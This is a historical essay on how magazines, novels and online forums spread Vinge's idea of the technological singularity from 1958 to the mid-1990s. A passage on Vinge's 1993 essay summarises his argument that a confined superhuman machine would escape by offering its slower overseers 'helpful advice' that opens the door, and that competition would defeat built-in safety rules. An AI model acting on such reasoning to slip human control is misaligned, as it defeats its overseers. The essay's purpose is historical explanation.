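# How magazines, novels and the internet spread the idea of the singularity in the 1980s and 1990s

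## The singularity idea before 1983 and the records of its spread

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds greater than human and people can no longer forecast what follows. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word this sense in the early 1980s and introduced it to a general audience in January 1983 in a short column for the magazine *Omni*. The ideas behind the column were older, and most had been in print for years in places where few people would have come across them.

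The word "singularity" covers at least three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. The first is that technology may create minds greater than human, either as machines or through intelligence amplification, Vinge's name for joining people to computers and networks. The second, accelerating change, is that technical progress as a whole may keep speeding up, which does not require a superhuman mind. The third is that there may be a date beyond which nobody can usefully predict what the world will be like. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings and names three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One of the nine meanings, almost the reverse of the rest, is the moment when progress stops accelerating and starts to slow.

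The mild versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict, as the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Someone who thinks progress follows smooth exponential curves can extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to make predictions for 2099. But if superhuman minds arrive before then, the pace of progress will depend on the speed of their hardware and will no longer follow the old curve. And if nobody can foresee what a greater mind will do, nobody can make a forecast for 2099. Yudkowsky illustrated that last point with chess, arguing that to know where the program Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as Deep Blue. Even a beginner, however, can predict quite safely who will win, so the argument applies to the moves but hardly to the result.

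Yudkowsky counted Vinge as the advocate of unpredictability, though Vinge's own emphasis was slightly different. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," and added that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches. When members of a mailing list tried to sort out the meanings five years later, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced the idea to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued progress and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand than past advances. On this account, forecasts fail because of superhuman minds. A 1985 article about ever faster computers is therefore not evidence that the idea of the singularity had reached its readers, since acceleration alone does not meet the definition.

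### Ulam and von Neumann, 1958

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technical progress is in an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, helped to design the first electronic computers and died in February 1957. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann*, for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. On the fifth of its 49 pages, Ulam briefly recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

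That is the whole passage, and it is weak evidence for what von Neumann thought. Ulam did not date the conversation or say which of the two men chose the word "singularity", and he put the preceding remark in quotation marks but not this one. Vinge nevertheless wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam's letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gives another, smaller reason not to rely on single words. In it, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as written in haste and still uncorrected, though there was time left for changes.

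Ulam's sentence describes acceleration and a break in history but, as Vinge noticed, no superhuman mind. It doesn't quite describe a limit to prediction either, because Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue, which is different from saying that we could not know about them. The mathematicians who read the *Bulletin* would have recognised "essential singularity" as the technical term for a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite. A page later, Ulam compared von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. The two images fit together well, because the method cannot give a function a value at an essential singularity, but Ulam did not connect them.

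In growth models, "singularity" has another mathematical sense. In one equation, which Sandberg takes from the economics of growth, knowledge X grows according to dX/dt = gX^φ. If φ = 1, growth is exponential, and X is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a definite date. With φ = 2 and a starting growth rate of 2 per cent a year, the solution is X = X₀/(1 − 0.02t), which becomes infinite in year 50; at a constant 2 per cent, X would not yet have tripled. Few people, if any, expect real progress to become infinite, and Vinge's claim does not require it. Sandberg complained that the word had still led people to assume such an infinity and ignore the whole idea as unphysical. If so, the name has made the idea somewhat less credible, but Sandberg gave no examples.

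### Good's intelligence explosion, 1965

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied what Ulam's sentence lacks, a mechanism. The argument takes up one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
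3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth needs a further assumption, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. To keep growing, each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, the process dies out after ten improvements in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), while at 1.1 the total passes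 a hundred by the twenty-sixth round and keeps climbing.

Good did answer a different objection, from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. Bowden's remark almost certainly reached more people than Good's reply did.

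The condition in the fifth step makes human control depend on advice from the machine that people need to control. Good knew that the machine could benefit or harm people. He wrote that its value would be enormous, "although the sign is uncertain", and that the human race might become redundant. Yet he left out the condition when he restated the argument in the paper's conclusions. Sandberg later quoted the famous paragraph but stopped just before the condition, as did Nick Bostrom (2005) in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Vinge quoted the condition but rejected it, arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Whether readers first saw Good as predicting a benefit or a danger could therefore depend on where the quotation ended.

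Good also thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built within the twentieth century, and expected it to change society "in an unimaginable way". That phrase is about as close as the paper comes to describing a limit on prediction. Julius Lukasiewicz made the point more directly in 1974, writing that a merely intelligent man was unlikely to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes that passage in a timeline of early arguments, along with a version of the intelligence explosion that Good had published in 1959. Both the explosion and the limit on prediction had thus been described nine years before the *Omni* column.

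Neither Good's publication nor Ulam's was sold on newsstands, and a general reader had no particular reason to look for either in a library. Good had given talks on the subject to a conference in Los Angeles and to a meeting of engineers. His paper then appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical surveys, and most of its 58 pages deal with memory, meaning and assemblies of brain cells. Ulam's readers were mathematicians. Good found it curious that people made the point "so seldom outside of science fiction", and most people who met a similar idea before 1983 probably did so in fiction. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), for instance, a program spreads through computer networks and finds ways to raise its own intelligence.

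### The media of the period

A newsstand magazine reached both subscribers and shop customers. Its publisher relied partly on advertising income and so had reason to count copies carefully. Many readers bought the magazine for something else and came across a given article by chance, which made *Omni* a very different outlet from a mathematical journal.

Science-fiction magazines such as *Analog* had fewer but more devoted readers. They printed stories alongside science articles, editorials and letters, so an idea from a story could reappear as an argument a few months later. Paperbacks kept the stories in circulation longer. Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in *Analog* in March 1966 and again in a paperback collection in 1987, after he had developed a related theory.

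Usenet, which started in 1980, was a worldwide system of public discussion groups. A user posted a message to a group on some subject, and the computers in the system passed copies to one another. For its first decade, most users worked or studied at universities and technology companies. Anyone with access could read and answer messages, and a reply might take hours rather than the months it took on a magazine's letters page.

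A mailing list is an email address that forwards every message to all its subscribers. People had to ask to join. The most important list for the spread of the singularity idea opened in 1991 and belonged to the Extropians, a mostly American movement that favoured life extension, free markets and the transfer of minds to computers.

The web page came last, becoming popular only after graphical browsers arrived in 1993. Authors could now publish without an editor and change the text later, and readers could find it years afterward through a link. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) dates from 1997, with a revision from 1998 and postscripts from 2000, 2005 and 2008. Bostrom dated each change, but many other authors did not.

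### What the surviving records can prove

A printed page is the most reliable record because it preserves the wording and usually the date, but it does not show who read it. It can also show what a writer knew. Vinge quoted Ulam and Good in 1993, so he had found both by then, but he may not have known either text in 1983. Nor do his quotations show that Ulam's readers in 1958 noticed the sentence that is now widely quoted.

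Circulation figures count the copies a magazine sold or distributed. They indicate roughly how many people could have seen a piece, but not how many read it, because several people may share one copy and a buyer may skip the piece.

Archives of Usenet and mailing lists show readers' reactions more directly. They preserve replies, with names and times, so a historian can see who objected and why. But they don't record the majority who read without posting, and they are incomplete. Muehlhauser wrote that the Extropians' messages from before 1998 were private by agreement among the subscribers. A commenter then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that the year was probably wrong. Even so, the public record begins about five years after the list did.

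Recollections can fill such gaps, but they can be imprecise or hard to trace. Bostrom, who took part in these circles, remembered that in the mid-1990s "many" people first met transhumanist views (the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits) through the Extropians' list. His testimony is useful evidence of the list's importance to its own members, but nobody counted how many people first met these views there. In the notes to the 1993 essay, Vinge reported a "clear recollection" of hearing in the 1960s about a moral rule of Good's, but he could not find the source and asked readers for help.

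None of these records can show whether presentation changed belief. If readers of a sober essay took the singularity more seriously than readers of a novel, the cause might be the essay or the kind of person who reads essays. An experiment can separate the two by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same claim and comparing their judgments. A difference larger than chance must then come from the version. But the participants live in the researcher's own time and have heard of artificial intelligence from many other places, so they are at best stand-ins for someone reading *Omni* in 1983.

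### Dates, 1958 to 2000

- May 1958: Ulam reports the "singularity" conversation in von Neumann's obituary.
- 1965: Good publishes the intelligence-explosion argument in *Advances in Computers*.
- 1981: Dell publishes Vinge's short novel *True Names* in paperback.
- 1982: Vinge uses the word "singularity" on a conference panel.
- January 1983: *Omni* prints Vinge's column.
- 1986: Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* appears.
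- 1988: Max More and Tom Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy*.
- 1991: The Extropians' mailing list opens.
- March 1993: Vinge contributes the essay to a symposium that NASA sponsors in Ohio.
- September 1998: Vinge and members of the Extropians' list debate what the word means.
- April 2000: *Wired* prints Bill Joy's warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

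## Vinge's 1983 column in Omni and the magazine around it

As far as Vinge could remember, he first used the word "singularity" in public in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. In a 2001 interview with the trade magazine *Locus*, he recalled thinking there that if anyone ever built a machine as intelligent as a person, things would soon be very different, because the new ideas would no longer come from people, so people could not know what they would be. He later told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the conference was AAAI-82, the national meeting of American AI researchers, and in a 2008 interview, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed it at Carnegie Mellon University. He remembered the other panelists as Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan.

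All of this comes from Vinge, nineteen years or more after the event, and no transcript of the panel has turned up. But his accounts are consistent, and they say that at the 1982 conference he met Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who already knew the argument and agreed with all of it, but disliked the word "singularity". Vinge would be unlikely to add that detail to make himself look original.

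Sheckley or Minsky could have suggested Vinge to *Omni*'s editors. Sheckley had been the magazine's fiction editor until September 1981, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Omni*, and Minsky wrote for it in April 1983. Nobody seems to have recorded how the column came about.

### The argument of the column

"First Word" was a page near the front of the magazine for opinion pieces by guest writers. Vinge's piece was about 900 words long. A historical dictionary of science fiction lists no earlier printed example of "singularity" in Vinge's sense.

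The key passage is five sentences long. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote, without saying there whether they would be machines. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass beyond "our understanding". The other three sentences are about science fiction. Vinge wrote that the singularity "already haunts" a number of writers, because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. A writer setting a story more than a century ahead, Vinge argued, needs a nuclear war in between so that the world remains intelligible.

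The war wrecks the laboratories, which holds back progress and keeps the characters recognisable. An author needs this delay because travel between the stars is presumably a long way off. If superhuman minds arrive first, any realistic story about such travel takes place in a world they have shaped, and a human author cannot describe a world that no human could understand. The passage also implies that Vinge expected the change before about 2083, since he thought stories set a hundred years ahead were already in trouble.

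This was an odd way to introduce the idea to a general reader. The only present-day sign of the singularity in those sentences is that novelists are struggling with their plots. Vinge was well placed to report that, but writers' difficulty in imagining the future is no reason to think that greater minds are coming. A science-fiction reader would have recognised the problem at once, but someone who had bought the magazine for the medical news could have taken it for shop talk.

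Even as advice to novelists, the passage goes too far, as Vinge's later work shows. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described several futures without a singularity. In one, computer hardware stops improving, perhaps because engineers run out of ideas or because software becomes too complex to manage. Vinge had set one of his novels thousands of years after such a levelling-off. A writer who wants human beings in a distant future therefore does not need the war, provided that progress stalls for some other reason.

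The comparison draws on two features of a black hole. At its centre, the equations of general relativity, which work elsewhere, stop giving usable answers. Farther out is the event horizon, which light cannot cross outwards, so nobody outside can see in. In the 2005 notes, Vinge took from mathematics the idea of "a place where the rules profoundly change" and from physics the idea that what follows is "less knowable" than the results of earlier advances.

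"Less knowable" is much weaker than "impenetrable", and Vinge weakened his claim a little further in the 2008 interview. He said that if the change took years, people might become more intelligent along the way, and the limit on their understanding might turn out to be "a moot point". The 1983 passage assumes that "our understanding" will stay as it is.

Some later accounts give the column the wrong date. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* puts it in January 1993, two months before the NASA symposium where Vinge presented the better-known essay. Vinge dated the column to January 1983 in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, where he called it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the 2005 notes place it on page 10. Author Wars' catalogue entry, *Omni, January 1983*, lists the issue as volume 5, number 4, with 132 pages and a price of $2.50.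 The wrong date makes the column look like a preview of the essay, but it appeared ten years earlier, and the novel *Marooned in Realtime* came out between the two.

### Omni's owners, editors and readers

Bob Guccione, the publisher of the pornographic magazine *Penthouse*, launched *Omni* in October 1978 with Kathy Keeton, his partner and later his wife, after first planning to call it *Nova*. Kirkus Reviews' *Visionary Omni Magazine* reports a budget of $5 million, plus $3 million for publicity, a first printing of a million copies and more than 100,000 subscribers. The money came from *Penthouse*, which Keith Ferrell, *Omni*'s last editor, described in Vice's *OMNI* as a "long-time fountain-of-cash". This money paid for full-page colour illustrations, the magazine's own typeface and the highest fiction fees in the science-fiction market.

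Six editors ran the American magazine in turn: Frank Kendig, Ben Bova, Dick Teresi, Gurney Williams III, Patrice Adcroft and Ferrell. Teresi, editor from October 1981 to June 1984, was in charge when Vinge's column appeared. Bova, who had come from the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, had done the most to set the tone. He told Vice that *Omni* was "a magazine about the future". To most people, he said, science was like spinach, good for you but boring, while the future was like lemon meringue pie.

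Bova told the historian W. Patrick McCray that the typical reader was "someone who reads the Sunday New York Times", well off and well educated. McCray reports this in *Making Scientific Americans* and adds that *Omni* appealed most to people aged 18 to 34, mostly single men with money to spend. Slate's *Is a robot shoveling your snow?* (2009) gives the same age range. McCray based part of his description on the magazine's advertisements for foreign cars, digital watches, early compact disc players, cigarettes and expensive liquor. In a *New York Times* column on advertising, Dougherty (1981) also named consumer electronics and liquor as *Omni*'s best categories. At *Scientific American* the largest category was corporate advertising, and its advertising director said companies liked to be there "for the quality image".

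This portrait is probably broadly right, but the evidence for it is thinner than it seems. Advertisements show only whom companies hoped to reach. Bova said only that he and his colleagues "liked to think of" their reader this way, and he had left more than a year before Vinge's column appeared. Copies also went to places that no advertiser had in mind. The reviewer in Black Gate's *Omni Magazine, November 1979* remembered flipping through several issues in a doctor's waiting room in about 1983.

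Science-fiction writers and serious fans were a smaller audience for this column, but perhaps a more important one. *Omni* printed only two or three stories an issue, but SF Encyclopedia says its high pay and wide sales gave it more prestige in science-fiction circles than that number would suggest. Vinge addressed his complaint about extrapolation to these writers and fans.

Vinge's "First Word" column probably ran in the British edition too. That edition usually had its own "First Word", but SF Encyclopedia reports that the British and American contents became the same with the first or second issue of volume 5, and Vinge's column was in the fourth.

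### How many people could have read it

Dougherty gives the best circulation figure near the date. In the second half of 1980, *Omni*'s audited circulation averaged 858,000, of which 650,885 were single copies. About three-quarters of buyers therefore chose the magazine issue by issue, mostly at newsstands, and sales in a given month depended on the cover and the competition. A six-month average doesn't show how many copies of a particular issue sold.

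| Date | Circulation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1980 | 858,000 (audited average) | Dougherty |
| 1983 | No figure found | |
| 1988 | Over a million (the peak) | SF Encyclopedia |
| 1994 | About a quarter below the 1988 level | SF Encyclopedia |

Some evidence suggests that *Omni*'s circulation was higher in 1983 than in 1980. Beverly Wardell, who sold the magazine's advertising, told Dougherty in April 1981 that circulation would pass a million within 12 to 15 months. Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, a review of McCray's book *The Visioneers*, puts the peak, at over a million, in the early 1980s. But Wardell's forecast was one that would please advertisers, and the review conflicts with SF Encyclopedia, which dates the peak to 1988. The market was also getting harder. The Scientist's *The Arrogance of Pop Science* describes a boom in popular science magazines that began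 to go wrong almost at once, with two titles closing by 1981. The safest estimate seems to be that *Omni* sold about 850,000 copies a month when the column appeared, and possibly a million.

Vinge's claim was therefore within reach of far more people than Good's or Ulam's had been. Whether *Omni* gave the idea a mass audience is harder to establish, although the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* starts its account of how Vinge popularised the idea with the column. If one buyer in ten read "First Word" and nobody shared a copy, 850,000 copies gave the column 85,000 readers. If two people saw each copy and half of them read the page, it had 850,000. Both sets of proportions are invented, and the circulation records give no reason to prefer either. The circulation figure also doesn't show how many readers understood the argument, believed it or could remember it a month later.

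Few people seem to have taken the idea up straight away. The historical dictionary's next example of the word after Vinge's column comes from the April 1989 issue of *Analog*, more than six years later. Volunteers supplied many of the dictionary's examples, so it has certainly missed some uses, including those in Vinge's own novel. Still, if *Omni* had made "singularity" a common word among hundreds of thousands of readers, someone would probably have found it in another magazine before 1989. Later readers seldom cited the column either. The page was obscure enough that Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, thanked Josh Calder for making the effort to find and scan it.

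Space colonies offer a rough comparison. Their chief promoter, the physicist Gerard O'Neill, had a best-selling book and appeared on *60 Minutes*, on *The Merv Griffin Show* and in *Omni*. By 1981 the L5 Society, the club for people who wanted to live in such colonies, had 4,000 members, according to *Reason*. If years of such publicity produced a few thousand active supporters, Vinge's one page in one issue could hardly have produced many.

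### UFOs and physicists in the same magazine

Some readers remember *Omni* more for its flying saucers than for its science. In the first issue, Guccione introduced it as a mixture of "science fact, fiction, fantasy and the paranormal", as quoted in *OMNI Magazine* (2010), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. The paranormal items ran in a bright red section called "Antimatter", where Slate found stories about alien interference in the Yom Kippur War, a haunted pizza factory and psychics who used tarot cards to "energize their pineal glands". The July 1980 issue printed a "UFO Update" alongside Stephen King's *Firestarter*, an interview and advertisements for vodka and a $599 home computer. *Omni Magazine*, an entry in the bibliographic database ISFDB, reports that the UFOs and the paranormal gave the magazine a reputation for eccentricity.

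Most of the evidence for *Omni*'s credulity comes from the years after Vinge's column, though a physicist who saw the haunted pizza factory might have given his forecast no further thought. Vice describes a taste for the paranormal that became increasingly visible towards the end. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote to ask whether *Omni* "wasn't getting a little too credulous about UFOs" during Ferrell's time as editor, which began in 1991. Ferrell replied that it was, but only on the covers. The three-part series "Cosmic Conspiracy", about government cover-ups of UFO sightings, ran in 1994, when the magazine was losing readers and advertising. By contrast, *OMNI Magazine, Issue 1* (2023) points out that James Oberg, who was known for debunking UFO claims, wrote the first "UFO Update" in 1978.

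Scientists don't seem to have been put off at the time. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Richard Feynman both gave interviews in *Omni*'s first year, and Francis Crick, Jonas Salk and E. O. Wilson also appeared in it. Sagan began contributing in August 1979 and kept contributing occasionally, even though the magazine printed an unflattering feature, "The Marketing of Carl Sagan", in June 1982.

Vinge's column appeared in "First Word", an especially respectable page of the magazine. The Author Wars catalogue lists Edwin Kintner, who had directed the US government's fusion energy programme, as its writer in May 1982, Minsky in April 1983 and George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, in June 1984. Readers who turned to page 10 in January 1983 had reason to expect somebody worth listening to. Minsky was willing to write for the page three months after Vinge had used it to predict the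 end of human understanding, and he did so again in May 1985.

McCray calls *Omni* "para-scientific", a term he borrowed from Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, who studied the dispute over nanotechnology. Para-scientific media lie between research journals and the general press, and scientists and outsiders argue in them before a mixed audience. In McCray's account, *Omni* reported on real science for people outside the elite, and it also covered subjects that *Scientific American* would not. A writer with a speculative claim and no experiment to report could hardly have published it in a journal. He could reach an audience in *Omni*, though he did not choose the articles printed alongside his.

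The other articles in *Omni* could have made Vinge's column seem either more or less credible. Amazing Stories' *Today's Favorite Magazine From The V1N1 Collection* complained that the magazine's science was "lending undue credibility" to nonsense, and that the mixture put off science-fiction readers who knew the difference. If the science could make a UFO report seem respectable, it could do the same for a forecast of superhuman minds. To decide between the two effects, a historian would need letters or reviews from 1983 in which people accepted or rejected Vinge's claim because of where they had read it, and none have turned up.

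Two other things may have mattered more than the UFOs. Vinge argued from the troubles of science-fiction writers, which made it easy for readers to treat the idea as fiction. *Omni* was also full of predictions. Its contributors promised a colony on the moon by 2010 and household robots to shovel the snow, and the *Omni Future Almanac* of 1982 forecast that Sweden would have "a largely automated robot society" by 2000. Vinge claimed that such forecasts would be worthless beyond a certain point, but a reader used to seeing many predictions every month could easily have taken his claim for another one.

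### Related coverage in Omni, 1980 to 1995

*Omni* went on printing articles and stories about computers, networks and very small machines for as long as it lasted. The pieces closest to Vinge's subject include:

- July 1980: O'Neill writes "First Word", as Author Wars' *First Word (Omni, July 1980)* records.
- July 1982: William Gibson's story "Burning Chrome" introduces the word "cyberspace". (Slate dates the word to a 1981 piece, but SF Encyclopedia gives the story and the month.)
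- January 1983: Vinge's column.
- April 1983: Minsky's first column.
- 1983: An article urges readers to go online, where *Omni* expects whole libraries and reviews of consumer products to follow.
- 1984: Doug Garr's "Home Is Where the Work Is" describes working from home by computer.
- May 1985: Minsky's second column.
- November 1986: Fred Hapgood's feature "Tinytech" explains nanotechnology, the proposal to build things molecule by molecule with tiny machines.
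- April 1995: The last monthly issue. Two quarterly issues follow before print publication ends that winter.

The editors put the word "nanotechnology" on the cover for the 1986 feature. According to SF Encyclopedia, *Omni* was almost certainly the first popular magazine to use the word. In 1980, three-quarters of buyers had bought single copies, and if that was still roughly true, many people would have seen the word on a newsstand without opening the magazine. "Singularity" appeared on page 10 of the January 1983 issue, so people had to open the magazine to see it.

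Nanotechnology also had more organized support than the singularity. K. Eric Drexler, its main advocate, published the book *Engines of Creation* in the same year as the cover and started the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson to promote the idea. Chemists later disputed his version of it. Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, another review of McCray's book, describes *Omni* as a forum for many of the discussions among supporters of space colonies and nanotechnology. Readers interested in those subjects could order books and join societies, but in 1983 readers of Vinge's column had no book or society on the singularity to turn to.

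## Vinge's 1993 essay and how it was copied

Vinge made the full case for the singularity in March 1993, in a paper called "The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". It included dates, objections and a reading list. He presented it at a small symposium in Ohio, and a magazine printed a shorter version that winter. Anyone could copy the paper without asking permission.

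### The argument

Vinge named four ways in which technology could produce a mind greater than human:

- Computers may become "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network may "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect.

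Vinge saw the existence of several routes as a reason for confidence. But the four routes are not independent, because all except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, as he noted himself. According to a comment in a later reprint of his essay, the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four routes would suffer.

Vinge based his forecast mostly on the trend in computer hardware, which he called "an amazingly steady curve". He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030".

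Vinge did not show how he arrived at those two years. They are close to an estimate by Moravec, which Vinge quoted with the date August 1992. Moravec expected hardware to match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Yet Vinge also thought that the software would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had gone well beyond the brain. If so, the machines should arrive later than the hardware, but his range of years allows almost no time for that delay.

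Vinge explained the runaway by comparing how fast evolution, people and machines solve problems. Natural selection is slow because it tests adaptations by letting animals live or die. People can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as large as the one between people and animals, and it could work on building a more intelligent machine. This is Good's intelligence explosion with an added analogy to evolution. The analogy makes it plausible that faster thinking speeds up progress, but, like Good's version, it does not show that each new mind would find the next one easy to build.

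In a symposium panel discussion printed in NASA's proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, raised a related weak point by asking how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that it couldn't, if designing a thing means understanding it as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But he said that programmers were already letting their tools generate partial solutions and keeping whatever worked, and that parents don't fully understand the children they create either.

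Vinge thought no one could prevent the singularity: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He believed this would hold even if every government understood and feared the danger. He did not discuss treaties, inspections or any technology that governments had managed to hold back, so his claim is more an assumption about competition than a finding.

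Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for five years in less than three minutes of the masters' time, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. The escape depends on the masters acting on that advice, which people who had built such a machine would presumably want to do.

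Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine, like the laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge again objected that competition would defeat the safeguard. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, and people competing with one another would choose the more capable and more dangerous model.

A fast-thinking prisoner would have only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, and he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after running at high speed for a thousand years. He thought human extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, because the new minds might use human-equivalent minds as components, some of them only to process signals.

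Vinge thought intelligence amplification was an easier route than AI because building on people avoids having to solve the hardest development problems again. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of a person and a computer, software that helps groups think together, and implants, which would help some stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. He had hoped to find a clearly safer path here but admitted that he had not. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than people, who evolved through millions of years of deadly competition.

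### How it might not happen

The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against machine intelligence, and Vinge accepted that if either was right, the singularity might never come.

His other condition concerned how far computers lagged behind brains in computing power. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the smaller gap would close in about 15 years and the larger one in about 50, well after 2030.

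A gap that large might never close, because hardware performance could stop improving. Engineers need more automated help as hardware becomes more complex, and Vinge expected performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s if they could not automate the design work. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would "wake up". People would probably see it as a golden age, he wrote, and it would also be the end of progress. This is one of the more useful passages in the paper because it gives readers a sign to look for and an approximate date.

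Vinge kept returning to the question without changing his mind. According to Brand's summary in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge described futures with no singularity in a 2007 talk, but began by saying that a singularity within a few decades was still the most likely outcome.

### Vinge's forecast of the idea's reception

Vinge also predicted how people would receive the idea. "For a while yet," he wrote, the critics of machine intelligence "will have good press." He thought they would deserve some of it, because until hardware matched the brain it was "probably foolish" to expect a machine equal to a person. That is a fair concession, but it also gave believers a way to discount criticism in the 1990s, since he had told them to expect a bad reception.

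Vinge expected the singularity to get more attention as it approached, until the idea became commonplace. He also expected ideas in general to spread faster. When he began writing, it was easy to come up with ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed "more like eighteen months". He offered no measurements and allowed that he might simply be losing his imagination with age. His own idea doesn't fit the trend well, since it was still far from commonplace ten years after the *Omni* column.

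### The symposium in Ohio

Vision-21 was a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland. Its members wanted somewhere to discuss ideas that were too immature for a formal project. According to the foreword of the proceedings, they met on March 30 and 31, 1993, at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's catalogue record, *Vision 21* (1993), places the meeting at the research centre instead. According to the record, the meeting was meant to encourage thinking about the technologies needed to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years".

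The committee invited four keynote speakers, including Moravec, who had each contributed to two different fields. The foreword introduces Vinge as a mathematician, a computer scientist and "a well-known science-fiction writer", so people at the meeting would have known that he wrote fiction.

The audience was tiny compared with *Omni*'s. NASA printed a list of 75 attendees, mostly the centre's staff and contractors. The list starts at the letter D and leaves out the general chairman, Sheila Bailey, so attendance was probably a little higher.

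Little evidence survives of what these people thought of the forecast. Notes from an informal session with Vinge cover computer-aided sculpture and public access to the internet, but record no challenge to his dates. The next day, listeners disputed Moravec's assumption that superhuman machines would go on competing with one another. On the panel, Carol Stoker, a planetary scientist at NASA, asked, if people were going to build machines that would put them out of business within 50 years, "is that where we want to be?"

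### Whole Earth Review and its readers

Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, returned to its sister magazine as guest editor for the summer of 1993. In that issue of Whole Earth Review (1993), he wrote that he had mostly chosen what he found "most interesting and available" the previous winter. He had wanted something from Vinge, whose novel *Marooned in Realtime* had "haunted" him. Vinge replied that he had just given a paper on the subject, then revised it and sent it to him. It appeared in the Winter 1993 issue, after the one Brand edited. Brand prompted the magazine version and not the essay itself, but this is still a documented case of a novel leading an editor to bring the idea to new readers.

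In his introduction to the magazine text, *Technological Singularity*, Brand wrote that he could think of no other technical paper with "so many references to science-fiction literature, as well it should", treating a possible embarrassment as a recommendation. He added that "True Names" was one of the stories that had inspired the people then building online culture, and that Vinge's latest novel had just won a Hugo, the main prize in science fiction.

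Brand was more careful about the claim itself. He was persuaded that accelerating technology was already distorting institutions and expectations, "whether or not" an event horizon lay ahead, but he left open whether superhuman minds would arrive.

*Whole Earth Review* sold far fewer copies than *Omni*. Its December 1992 masthead gives a subscription circulation of 23,320. By November 1994, it had 22,000 subscribers and a newsstand circulation of 24,000. If the Winter 1993 issue sold about as many, some 46,000 copies carried the essay, roughly a twentieth of *Omni*'s audited circulation in 1980.

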